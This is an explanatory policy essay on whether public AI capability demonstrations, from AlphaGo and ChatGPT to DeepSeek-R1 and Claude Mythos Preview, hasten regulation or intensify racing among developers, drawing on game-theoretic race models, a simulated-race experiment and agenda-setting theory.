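# Do public demonstrations of AI capability speed up regulation or intensify racing?

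## What the question asks and how it can be tested

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) often demonstrate new systems in public by staging a match against a human champion, opening a chatbot to everyone, or publishing test results. Both lawmakers and competing developers see these demonstrations. Some people in AI policy expect lawmakers to respond with rules, since few legislators will regulate an ability they have never seen at work. Others expect competitors to respond by spending more, releasing systems earlier, and testing them less.

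A single demonstration of AI capability can be followed by both moves toward regulation and signs of racing. On 7 April 2026 the US company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a frontier model (a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability so far) that had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in widely used software. Anthropic did not release it to the public. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) points out that such a warning reaches both the people who can repair the software and a competitor who wants to know whether it is falling behind. Eighteen days before the announcement, the White House had published a framework meant to leave US companies largely free of AI rules, according to GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation?* (2026). By early May its officials were discussing safety tests for new models, according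 to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). The head of OpenAI, Anthropic's main US rival, dismissed the announcement as fear-based marketing, and OpenAI widened access to its own cybersecurity program. However, that program had been running since February, and some of the officials' plans also predated Mythos. Whether the announcement caused any of this depends a good deal on what one means by regulation, racing and cause.

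### Kinds of demonstration

A capability demonstration is a public event that shows what an AI system can do. A company's private briefing to a minister does not count, because rivals and voters learn nothing from it. Systems of similar ability can also get different amounts of publicity. In June 2026 OpenAI released a cybersecurity model that rivalled Mythos, and Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) found that OpenAI met much less fanfare and political pushback than Anthropic had.

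Demonstrations differ most in what outsiders can do with the system afterwards. In a contest, they can only watch. When AlphaGo, a program built by Google's subsidiary DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in Seoul, tens of millions of people in China watched the live streams, by Google's count, but the public could not use the program. A consumer product is open to anyone who wants to try it. OpenAI (2022) offered its chatbot ChatGPT free of charge and described the launch as a step in iterative deployment, which means releasing a series of increasingly capable systems so that society can adapt gradually. In a preview, the developer publishes samples of the system's work and gives access to a chosen few, as OpenAI did when it introduced its video generator Sora in *Creating video from text*. OpenAI began selling Sora to subscribers ten months later (Crouse 2024, *OpenAI's Sora*).

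Publishing a model's weights, the numbers it acquired in training, gives outsiders far more access. Anyone can download, run and modify the model, and the developer cannot recall the copies. The Chinese company DeepSeek (2025) released its R1 model this way, under a licence that allows commercial use. At the other extreme, a developer announces a capability and withholds the system. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave outsiders technical details of some flaws that software makers had already repaired. For many other flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that lets people confirm later that the finding existed.

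Five events, one of each kind, supply most of the evidence on the question.

| Date | System and developer | Kind | What the public saw | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | AlphaGo, Google DeepMind | Contest | A 4–1 win over Lee Sedol | Nobody outside, as far as the public was concerned |
| 30 November 2022 | ChatGPT, OpenAI | Consumer product | A chatbot on a website | Anyone, free of charge |
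| 15 February 2024 | Sora, OpenAI | Preview | Generated video clips up to a minute long | Safety testers and some artists; paying subscribers from 9 December 2024 |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek | Published weights | A model that DeepSeek rated level with OpenAI's o1 | Anyone, including to modify and sell |
| 7 April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic | Capability announced, model withheld | Test scores and examples of software flaws | More than fifty selected organisations |

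Developers do not fully control how big a demonstration becomes. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues, 2025) describes the ChatGPT launch as a carefully staged media event. But according to an insider account that Willison (2023) reproduced, some OpenAI employees bet on how many people would use the tool in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, while a million people had signed on within five days. The size of the audience matters more for judging a demonstration's effects than what the company intended.

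### From attention to a rule that lasts

"Speeding up regulation" covers four steps: attention, a proposal, a binding rule, and a rule still in force later. An event can move an issue through one of these steps without moving it any further.

Attention comes when officials and the public start to treat AI as something governments should deal with. Political scientists call a sudden event that draws both groups to a problem at the same time a focusing event. Accidents are the familiar examples, but Rauchfleisch and colleagues extend the idea to product launches. Unlike accidents, which highlight a technology's risks, impressive feats highlight its potential, so a demonstration may leave a minister keener on AI than before.

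Researchers can measure this step if they are careful. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports surveys of 524 local elected officials in spring 2022 and 504 a year later, after ChatGPT's launch. Any difference between the two surveys also reflects whatever else influenced officials that year. Overall opinion may shift because different people are speaking. In 3.8 million tweets about ChatGPT, Rauchfleisch and colleagues found that the tone grew more critical mainly because sceptics joined the discussion late; the early enthusiasts had not changed their minds.

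A proposal exists once someone who can introduce it has written down what developers must do. Attention can stay high for a long time without one. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) compares opinion pieces published in leading Swedish newspapers before and after ChatGPT's release. The debate had become more substantive and more concerned with risk, but according to the preliminary findings, academics were leading it and politicians were relatively quiet.

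A binding rule is a law, regulation or order that a court or agency can enforce, which excludes voluntary commitments, even official-looking ones. On 2 June 2026 the White House issued an executive order on reviewing highly capable models before release. The law firm Paul Weiss describes the 30-day process as voluntary; if so, the order is not a binding rule. Rules tend to pass in a policy window, a short period in which a problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide. In May 2026 Washington had the problem and several half-formed proposals, but officials could not agree on what to do, according to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026). By September Basu (2026), in *Washington's AI paralysis*, thought consensus on federal AI regulation was almost unimaginable that year.

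A rule also has to last, and if it lapses, the date is little use without the reason. President Biden's executive order required AI developers to submit the results of their safety tests, and President Trump revoked it on his first day in office. Export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models were even shorter-lived. According to Zimmermann (2026), in *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field*, the US government had lifted them by mid-July 2026, after Anthropic added safeguards. Trump rejected the purpose of Biden's order, whereas the export controls may have ended because they had achieved what officials wanted.

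### When competition becomes racing

Racing means speeding up development or release, or cutting safety work, because decision-makers believe a rival is ahead or close behind. They may race even when that belief is wrong. A developer's or state's lead is the gap in capability between it and its nearest rival, and a demonstration can change estimates of that lead without changing the lead itself.

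Some experimental evidence supports basing the definition on belief about position. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) put pairs of participants in a simulated race and let them choose between Safe and Unsafe development. An unsafe move brought a larger immediate reward and faster progress, but it raised the player's own chance of a setback if they won or tied. Falling behind made participants more likely to choose Unsafe. A company also has customers, lawyers and a board, so this two-player game is better evidence that the mechanism exists than of how strong it is.

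Racing takes four forms. A developer can invest more in chips, staff and data centres, release a model earlier than planned, or do less safety work by shortening or dropping tests. A government can start a state programme that funds or directs AI development in order to catch up or stay ahead. Investment and state programmes appear in budgets, so outsiders can observe them more easily than the other two. Companies seldom publish their original release dates, and a skipped test may leave no public trace.

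Companies can invest more in AI without racing in the harmful sense. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) explains why competition need not hurt safety. If buyers can tell a safe product from an unsafe one, they pay more for the safe one, and a company that sells a dangerous product loses its reputation or ends up in court. The argument is weaker when buyers cannot judge the product, as is usual with complex AI models, or when the harm falls on people who never bought it. Competitive pressure can then lead companies to invest less in safety than they otherwise would.

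*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reaches a similarly mixed view. It argues that rivalry raises research spending, which can produce too much or too little safety research, depending on the returns to that research. Fierce competition should encourage companies to spend on preventing many kinds of accident, but the paper argues that they neglect rare catastrophes. The evidence includes a growing number of reports that leading companies have rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities.

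So a larger budget counts as harmful racing only if it comes with earlier release or less safety work. The same test applies to state programmes, since a government can fund AI research for many reasons. This fits the definition in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, which links competitive dynamics to a higher risk that developers release unsafe and error-prone systems.

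### Tests of attribution

Attribution means judging whether a release caused a later decision or merely came before it. Nobody can observe 2023 without ChatGPT, so the evidence is indirect. The judgment depends mainly on five questions.

1. Was a draft under way before the event? If so, the event may have hastened or reshaped the rule, but it did not originate it. In May 2026 Axios reported on a White House plan for the Pentagon to lead safety testing of AI models that governments use. One source said the plan had been in the works before Mythos.

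2. Was the money planned already? In late January 2025 fear of DeepSeek wiped over $1 trillion off US stocks. President Trump had announced a privately funded $500 billion push for AI infrastructure just days before, as Meyer (2025) noted. Anyone who counts that sum as a response to the shock has the order wrong.

3. Do decision-makers name the event? Trump did, calling DeepSeek's rise a wake-up call. Ding gives a cleaner instance: OpenAI itself reported starting work on a famous mathematical problem, Navier–Stokes, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. But people also name events to justify what they have already done. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, citing R1 as evidence that the president was right to rescind the Biden order. Trump had rescinded it on 20 January 2025, the very day DeepSeek released R1.

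4. Did similar places that saw the same event act differently? If they did, the event cannot be the whole explanation, and the difference probably lies in something local, such as a bill that was ready or a government that wanted one.

5. Did the change last? A burst of activity that ends with the headlines is weak evidence that the event altered anybody's plans.

A demonstration can appear to both speed up regulation and intensify racing, as an invented case shows. In March, a company in the country of Arland demonstrates on live television a program that copies any voice from ten seconds of speech. In June, Arland's parliament passes a law that requires labels on copied voices. In July, the company's chief rival launches its own voice program and opens a large data centre. At first glance, the broadcast seems to have led to the law, the rival's program and the data centre.

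The law had existed as a printed bill since the previous autumn. The committee chair had expected a vote the following spring, and she mentioned the broadcast in the speech where she asked for an earlier one. The demonstration therefore brought the law forward by most of a year but did not affect its wording. The broadcast did not cause the rival to build its data centre, because the rival had signed the building contract two years before. However, the company had planned to launch its voice program in December, and an internal message gives the broadcast as the reason for cutting testing from four months to one, which is racing in the harmful sense. People in neighbouring Velmark watched the same broadcast, but no bill was waiting there and parliament passed nothing, which suggests that the waiting bill mattered as much as the event. Arland's law is still in force three years later.

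The internal message is rarely available in real cases. Ding concedes that public records cannot establish whether the Mythos announcement altered OpenAI's release schedule. Timing alone can easily mislead. OpenAI unveiled Sora on the day Google launched a new version of its Gemini model, and Android Authority's *OpenAI's new AI model transforms text into 60 second videos* (2024) presented this as one company refusing to be outdone by the other. The shared date is equally consistent with that explanation and with coincidence.

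### Why one event can do both

A public demonstration of AI capability can both speed up regulation and intensify racing, because lawmakers and competitors draw different lessons from it. A developer can bring forward a release within weeks, while a legislature usually needs months or years to act.

Regulation and racing also affect each other. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do. Each player compares the payoff from leading with the payoff from following. A disaster would cost the leader and the follower the same amount, so that cost cancels out of the comparison. A frightening event can therefore convince every player that a disaster would be worse than they had thought without reducing the pressure to move first. It can even speed up the race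 if players rate their own prospects above their rival's. Slowing the race requires changing the payoffs, for instance with a rule that makes developers liable for the harm they cause. In this model, then, regulation is the way an alarming demonstration could reduce racing. The result relies on the assumption that whoever comes second gets almost nothing, which is hard to reconcile with a market where several developers sell competing models.

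Competition can also influence regulation. Sacks cited a rival's progress with R1 as a reason to have fewer rules, so the same event can spur competitors and weaken the case for regulating them.

That leaves four possible combinations:

- Rules and racing. Lawmakers pass a binding rule because of the demonstration, and rivals hurry because of it.
- Rules without racing. Lawmakers act, and rivals keep to their plans, perhaps because the event taught them little that they did not know.
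- Racing without rules. Rivals hurry while bills stall, or while officials loosen existing rules in the name of competition.
- Neither. The event passes, or new laws and new spending do appear but were coming anyway.

The same demonstration can fall into different categories in different countries. A case can also change category over time, when a legislature repeals its rule or a rival that had held back decides to catch up.

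## What rivals learn from a demonstration, and when it makes them rush

Competitors who watch a demonstration can learn that the capability is possible, that people want it, and how far behind they are. Each lesson affects a different part of the decision to rush, and not all of them encourage rushing.

### Three pieces of news

Before anyone has built a technology, a developer must spread its effort over approaches that may all fail. After one success, every rival knows that at least one approach works. The atomic bomb shows how much that kind of knowledge matters. According to *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), physicists' estimates in 1939–40 of the uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing key results. By 1942 the range had narrowed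 so much that the US could forecast when its bombs would be ready, and spending soared. Those scientists narrowed the range by their own research, whereas a public demonstration spares competitors some of that work. How much it spares them depends on what is made public: AlphaGo's match proved that a program could beat a champion, while published model weights also give rivals a working copy.

A company can know that a system works and still not know whether anyone wants it. Google already had language models when ChatGPT appeared, so it mostly learned that there was an audience for them. Evidence of demand gives a company more to lose by waiting or coming second. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. But a rival's launch can also be a reason to hold back. *AI Safety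 and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that firms may delay their own entry to learn from a competitor's experiment without paying for it. In the same model, a first-mover advantage can cause premature launches, which become more likely as the firms' technologies grow more alike.

News about position is the least reliable of the three because developers choose which results to show, but decision-makers still act on it. Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one. Most of the formal work on AI races concerns this kind of news.

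### How a lead buys safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability *c* between 0 and some maximum *µ*, then picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

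Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. If a team succeeds, each losing team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A losing team does not care who wins if *e* = 0, while a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if *e* = 1.

Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the second team accepts defeat, it expects (1 − *e*)*s*, where *s* is the leader's safety level. To overtake, it must cut its own safety below *s* − Δ, which is then the most it can expect to gain. So overtaking does not pay as long as

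*s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader therefore chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, or total safety if Δ/*e* exceeds 1. This is the most caution it can take without giving the second team a chance to overtake it, and taking less would add risk with no benefit.

With an enmity of 0.5 and a wide lead of 0.4, the leader's safety is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, so the chance of disaster is 20%. The second team would get 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 by conceding and at most 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 by overtaking, so it has nothing to gain from cutting corners. With the same technology and enmity but a narrow lead of 0.05, the leader's safety falls to 0.1 and the chance of disaster rises to 90%.

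| Chance of disaster | Enmity 0.2 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide lead (0.4) | 0% | 20% | 60% |
| Narrow lead (0.05) | 75% | 90% | 95% |

In these terms, a demonstration that reveals strong demand raises *e*, because losing the market now costs more. Teams learn which row they are in when a demonstration reveals their position.

To see whether teams would be better off not knowing, Armstrong and colleagues compare the case above with two others. In one, no team knows even its own capability. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/*µ*, and winning rather than losing is worth *se*. With *n* teams, it also adds a risk of ε/*n*, because the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway. The gain equals the added risk when *s* = *µ*/(*en*). In the other case, each team knows its own capability but nobody else's, so weak teams take risks and strong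 ones are careful.

For two teams with *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2, the chance of disaster averages 0% when neither team knows either capability, 33% when each knows only its own, and 42% when both capabilities are public. The paper calls this increase in risk the curse of too much information. But when *e* and *µ* are both 0.5, the figures are 50%, 78% and 67%, so public knowledge is safer than private knowledge.

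Total ignorance is the safest condition in both examples. AI companies can hardly remain ignorant, because they test their own models constantly, so the practical choice is between private and public knowledge.

### Wide gaps calm a race and narrow gaps heat it

Emery-Xu and colleagues take up that choice in a race between two states. They drop the assumption that the higher score always wins. In their version luck plays a part, and a parameter *m*, the decisiveness of the race, sets how much a small edge is worth:

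chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × edge in score)).

With an edge of 0.1, a state wins 55% of the time if *m* is 2 and 88% if *m* is 20. The older model is the case where *m* is infinite.

Making capabilities public then has two opposite effects. If states learn they are far apart, they compete less, because the laggard has little to gain by cutting corners and the leader has room to be careful. If they learn they are close, they cut safety drastically. Which effect is larger depends on *m*. In the paper's main example, which has high enmity, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when *m* is below about 6 and more dangerous above it.

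This is because, when capabilities are public, the danger comes from closely matched states. Once luck matters more, cutting corners gains them little, and both quickly become more careful. When each state knows only its own capability, much of the danger comes from weak states that cannot tell whether their opponent is also weak, and these states adjust more slowly.

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. Washington had known about the Soviet programme but underestimated it, and President Eisenhower made speed a priority for the American one only after the launch suddenly revealed a small Soviet lead. One US attempt failed in December, and a US satellite reached orbit in January 1958.

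That same October, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted, without offering proof, that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force believed it was far behind. By 1961 the US had built 40 long-range missiles, then learned that the Soviets had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that credible information about Soviet capabilities might have prevented that race. South Africa, by contrast, kept its nuclear weapons secret. It assembled the first in 1979 and five more by 1990, and no rival raced to match it.

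These cases illustrate the model but don't test it. Sputnik and the missile boast came from the same government in the same month, so it is hard to say which of them moved Washington. The response to Sputnik is also clearer evidence of hurry than of neglect of safety. Still, the distinction between a feat and a boast applies to AI, and announcing a capability while withholding the system falls somewhere between the two.

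The paper concludes that openness helps in the early stages of a technology and secrecy helps near the end, when everyone knows which steps lead to success. Demonstrations complicate this, because proof that an approach works probably makes a race more decisive. A demonstration may therefore reveal the gap between rivals and also make a small gap dangerous. AI companies that build similar models by similar methods look closer to the late stage than the early one. In 2023 Emery-Xu and colleagues gave the excitement over language models as an example of hype that could raise risk for no good reason, but that excitement now looks better founded than the example implied.

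### When the laggard gambles

The formula Δ/*e* implies that a tie is the worst position. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a working paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), reaches a different answer by letting the race run for many periods. In its model, two states gradually learn more about a technology. In each period they can wait, deploy the most powerful version they can build, or deploy a weaker version that they understand better. The more powerful version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster.

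A laggard with a weak system waits, because deploying it would risk a disaster for almost no chance of winning. A laggard with a fairly good system and a lot to lose deploys at once, at the limit of what it understands. If that laggard caught up, it could get the same performance from a version it understood better, so the total risk would fall. Whether a gap or a tie is more dangerous depends roughly on the enmity between the rivals multiplied by the chance that the laggard's present system settles the race. A gap is more dangerous when that product is high, and a tie is more dangerous when it is moderate. When it is very low, neither side takes any risk.

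The paper compares this to runners near the finish. Those who are level have a fair chance without cheating, and those far behind give up. Those slightly behind can win only by cutting a corner. The leader may also hurry, to end the race before the one behind causes a disaster that would hurt both.

The two models differ mainly in whether a competitor can gain by waiting. In *Racing to the Precipice*, each team makes one choice and the race ends. In the later model, a state that waits may understand the technology better by the next period. Commercial AI looks more like the later model, since companies release new systems every few months and can learn between releases. If so, the rival most likely to react badly to a demonstration is a company somewhat behind, with a product nearly ready and a market to defend.

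Stafford and colleagues also find that making a powerful technology safer can raise total risk, because it tempts players who would otherwise have held back. A demonstration that passes without incident might do the same, by persuading rivals that the system is safer than they had feared.

Secrecy also looks less attractive when firms compete over a long period, because concealment that protects safety in a single contest can then undermine it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms continuously choose a speed, from a full pause to a flat-out race. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and the risk of disaster appears when the leading firm gets ahead of it. Firms that are level with each other both pause if they are only a little ahead of safety research, and both race if they are far ahead. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), hidden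 capabilities make such restraint harder to sustain in a model of this type by Fudenberg and Koh. This is probably because a firm that cannot see its rival's progress cannot tell whether the rival is still holding back.

### More competitors and more money

A demonstration can also attract new companies and investors to the race by proving that a product works and sells. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Speed improves a firm's chance of getting there first, while safety work lowers the chance of catastrophe but delays arrival.

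When more firms share the same pool of resources, each puts a larger fraction into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. Firms expect to benefit from achieving AGI only when there are fewer than a critical number of them. Above that number, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. The reason is again that dropping out gives no protection from a shared catastrophe, so a firm may as well try to win, as Dziuda put it in an article by her university's policy school, UChicago Harris (2026).

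More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. They also make it safer when the number of firms is below the critical number, because a well-funded firm can afford both speed and precautions, but more dangerous when the number is above it. An investment boom after a demonstration could therefore make AGI safer if the money goes to a few existing developers, or more dangerous if it funds many new ones.

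Theorists disagree, though, about how adding competitors affects the danger. Polborn (2025), in *Competitively Irresponsible*, finds that two competitors are enough to create the danger, that the most reckless one determines how much risk everybody takes, and that additional players make the race less reckless. Polborn also co-wrote the 2026 model, so the difference must come from the assumptions. In *Racing to the Precipice*, more teams mean more danger when capabilities are public. With *e* and *µ* both at 1, the chance of disaster is 67% for two teams and 83% for five. But when capabilities are private and matter a lot, extra teams reduce the danger, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that gambled.

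### What people did in a simulated race

All of these results describe players who calculate perfectly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, reports a simulated race among 338 people recruited online, each representing a company. In every round, a Safe choice moved the company one step forward and an Unsafe choice moved it one and a half.

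| Your choice | Your payoff if the rival plays Safe | Your payoff if the rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

A race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2. The winner then risked losing everything. The probability of this was the fraction of rounds in which they had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

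The researchers registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but the Unsafe share was about 56% in both groups. They also expected appetite for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict Unsafe play, but it did not. Unsafe play was clearly more common, at 64%, only in the 10% group, which they added later.

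People in the 90% group kept choosing Unsafe more than half the time, even though two players who always chose Unsafe could expect about 7 units each, compared with 59 each for two who always chose Safe.

When the researchers then looked for other patterns, the clearest was that people followed their opponent. After a rival's Unsafe move, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe in the next round more than doubled in one version of the analysis. In the type of regression the researchers had registered beforehand, the effect was smaller and just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. People who began with an Unsafe move also tended to play Unsafe later.

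The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often when both players had just chosen Safe, but this result was significant in one version of the analysis and not in another. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, those who were behind were estimated to choose Unsafe less often. The paper warns against reading any of these patterns as causal.

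The first finding suggests that a company watching a competitor's launch may imitate the rival's visible risk-taking even when its own position has barely changed. The experiment cannot show whether people would be calmer if they knew less, because every player saw the rival's moves, progress and accumulated risk after each round.

### What the models leave out

Most of these models have two players, but more than two companies compete at the frontier. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) ran the same race with three to five players, using language models in place of people. Unsafe play did not rise or fall steadily as the group grew, and the pattern differed between language models. Some of them recited the rules correctly but lost track of the race, so the results are weak evidence of how companies would behave.

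In the theories, either everyone has the information or no one does, but a real demonstration is one-sided. When one developer publishes its test scores, a competitor can work out the gap between them, while the developer that published still cannot. The competitor may then respond with its own demonstration, for commercial more than scientific reasons.

Rivals can also learn what a competitor can do without a demonstration. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out spying and voluntary disclosure, and note that Soviet espionage probably sped up the Soviet bomb by a year or two. In AI, a rumour can be enough, as when OpenAI began work on the Navier–Stokes problem after hearing of a breakthrough elsewhere. If a company's engineers already know what a competitor has built, they learn little from the demonstration. But the company's customers and investors may still be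 surprised, and they can push it to hurry.

The first three race models also leave out regulators, but a rule could lower *e* by making losing less bad. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add a pledge by every firm to give away part of any enormous profits. Suppose that firms pledge 90% of the winnings and consider the money going to good causes 40% as bad as a disaster. Effective enmity then falls from 0.5 to about 0.08. In the narrow race above, with a lead of 0.05, the leader's safety rises from 0.1 to 0.64. A tax spent on similar causes would work similarly.

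A legal minimum would act on *s* directly, since no team could win by going below it. But *s* is a number in the model, whereas a real regulator has to judge a developer's safety from tests and documents that the developer may have produced itself.

Developers may even want such a rule. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that firms may support regulation because limits on everyone ease the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. That would help explain why some AI executives have called for stricter rules while spending billions on development.

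## How a demonstration reaches lawmakers

A few executives can decide to speed up a company's work after a rival's launch, but a law needs a majority of legislators, a text to vote on, and a reason to vote this year. Since the 1970s, political scientists have studied how issues reach that point, mostly in fields such as pollution, poverty and nuclear power. Their findings apply fairly well to AI demonstrations, although many of the events they studied, unlike a typical demonstration, harmed people.

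### The proposal usually comes first

In 1984, the American political scientist John Kingdon published a study of how the US federal government chooses what to work on. As *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* (Cairney, 2018) explains, Kingdon described three processes, which he called streams, that run separately most of the time: people compete for attention to their problems, specialists develop solutions, and politicians gain or lose the motive to act. A policy window opens only when all three line up.

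Kingdon found that solutions usually exist before officials turn to a problem. A workable proposal can take years or decades to develop, as specialists circulate it, criticise it, amend it and get used to it. Officials' attention moves on quickly, so when they want to act, they choose from existing proposals. They also tend not to dwell on a problem that nobody offers to solve.

This gives an advantage to policy entrepreneurs, people who keep a proposal ready until there is a chance to advance it. They can be lobbyists and campaigners or, according to Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), less visible analysts and academics. Kingdon wrote that they "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand" (reproduced in Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success*). But most policy windows close before anyone can use them, according to Cairney and Zahariadis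 (2016).

A public demonstration of AI mainly affects the first stream. It does not supply a draft law, and it changes politicians' motives only if voters or donors care. It also does not settle what the problem is. Cairney distinguishes uncertainty, a lack of facts, from ambiguity, where the same facts support several descriptions of the problem. Anyone who tried ChatGPT in December 2022 learned something about what it could do, but people still disagreed about whether the problem was cheating in schools, lost jobs, false news, human extinction or falling behind China. Each description implied a different law or none.

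Kingdon's framework can be made to fit almost any outcome after the fact, and Cairney complains that most scholars apply it superficially. It is more useful before an event, for asking whether a draft policy exists and whether anyone in power wants it.

### Long calm and sudden change

The political scientists Baumgartner and Jones traced attention to US policy issues over about fifty years and found long periods of small adjustments interrupted by abrupt change. When few people are paying attention, a small circle of officials, specialists and companies can control policy in a field. Widespread attention brings in newcomers who describe the problem differently and may take it to another committee, court or level of government.

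How abrupt the changes are depends largely on institutional friction, the term True, Jones and Baumgartner use in *Punctuated-Equilibrium Theory* for the resistance that institutions add between the public's priorities and the government's decisions. A committee chair can call a hearing almost at will, whereas a federal law normally needs the approval of both chambers of Congress and the president. Activity follows attention closely when friction is low, but high friction produces long periods of little activity followed by sudden bursts.

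Speeches, hearings and task forces should appear within weeks of an AI demonstration, but they are poor evidence that a law is coming. If no law passes within a year, the demonstration may still have had an effect, because pressure can build until a later event leads to a law. This possible delay makes the idea hard to test on AI, which has had mass attention for only about four years.

### How long attention lasts

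In *Up and down with ecology*, Downs (1972) argued that most American domestic issues go through the same cycle. At first only some experts and interest groups worry. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, which is confident that somebody can fix the problem quickly. Next, people realise that a fix would be expensive and that part of the problem comes from arrangements that benefit millions of them. Interest declines as some people get discouraged, some feel threatened and others get bored, and a newer issue takes over. The old problem then stays in the background and occasionally regains attention.

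According to Downs, issues that go through this cycle have three features: the problem hurts a minority, the arrangements behind it benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and the problem is not exciting, or no longer is. AI plausibly has the first two, since its worst harms have so far fallen on relatively few people, while many people use the products and would notice a restriction. It mostly lacks the third, because developers release something new every few months and each release can revive public interest. Attention to AI may therefore come in repeated waves.

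Each wave still leaves little time for drafting. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) found that organisational activity peaks when public concern does or immediately afterwards. More encouragingly, Downs argued that the offices and programmes governments create at the peak almost always survive the decline in concern. The institute for testing AI models that the Biden administration announced in 2023 outlived the revocation of Biden's executive order under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

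### Ability without harm

Thomas Birkland, who developed the idea of the focusing event in the 1990s, worked mainly on disasters such as earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. In his definition, a focusing event does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, and the harm falls on a particular place or group. The people affected then have a reason to organise and can testify at hearings, and pictures of the damage make it hard for an industry to deny the problem.

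A demonstration of AI usually shows only that a system can do something, as when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, and nobody is injured. Without victims to testify, experts and campaigners have to argue about harms that haven't happened yet, while their opponents can point to benefits the audience has just seen. Politicians may as easily fund the technology as restrict it. If Birkland's account is right, demonstrations should lead to rules more slowly than equally prominent disasters do. The exceptions should be demonstrations soon followed by injury to identifiable people, such as a faked sexual video of a real person.

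The Mythos announcement comes closer to Birkland's definition of a focusing event than AlphaGo or ChatGPT did, because a system that can find flaws in widely used software can also help someone break into it.

### From the first headlines to a vote

In the simplest account, a demonstration leads to a law because the press covers it, voters worry, legislators hold hearings, somebody has a draft ready, and the chamber votes. Researchers have measured some of these steps around the launch of ChatGPT, and the process can fail at any step.

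Some launches never attract enough coverage to reach lawmakers. OpenAI's image generator DALL·E drew much less discussion than ChatGPT. Rauchfleisch and colleagues suggest this was because more jobs depend on writing than on pictures, people find generated text harder to recognise, and Microsoft's backing gave ChatGPT credibility.

Coverage may also not worry people. Rauchfleisch and colleagues studied tweets from 1.6 million users in the two months after ChatGPT's launch. About 51% of the tweets were neutral towards ChatGPT and 31% were positive, which leaves fewer than one in five negative. People in occupations that need programming skills joined the discussion early, while those in writing occupations joined later and were less positive. The number of tweets fell in mid-December and recovered in January, after news of Microsoft's investment and a paid version of ChatGPT.

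One wave of anger from writers, editors and art directors began on 10 December, after a user described publishing a children's book made with ChatGPT and other AI tools. This fits Birkland's account, since a particular group could see a threat to its livelihood. But Twitter users are a poor sample of voters, and the researchers classified each tweet's stance with a language model that was 87% accurate in a manual check.

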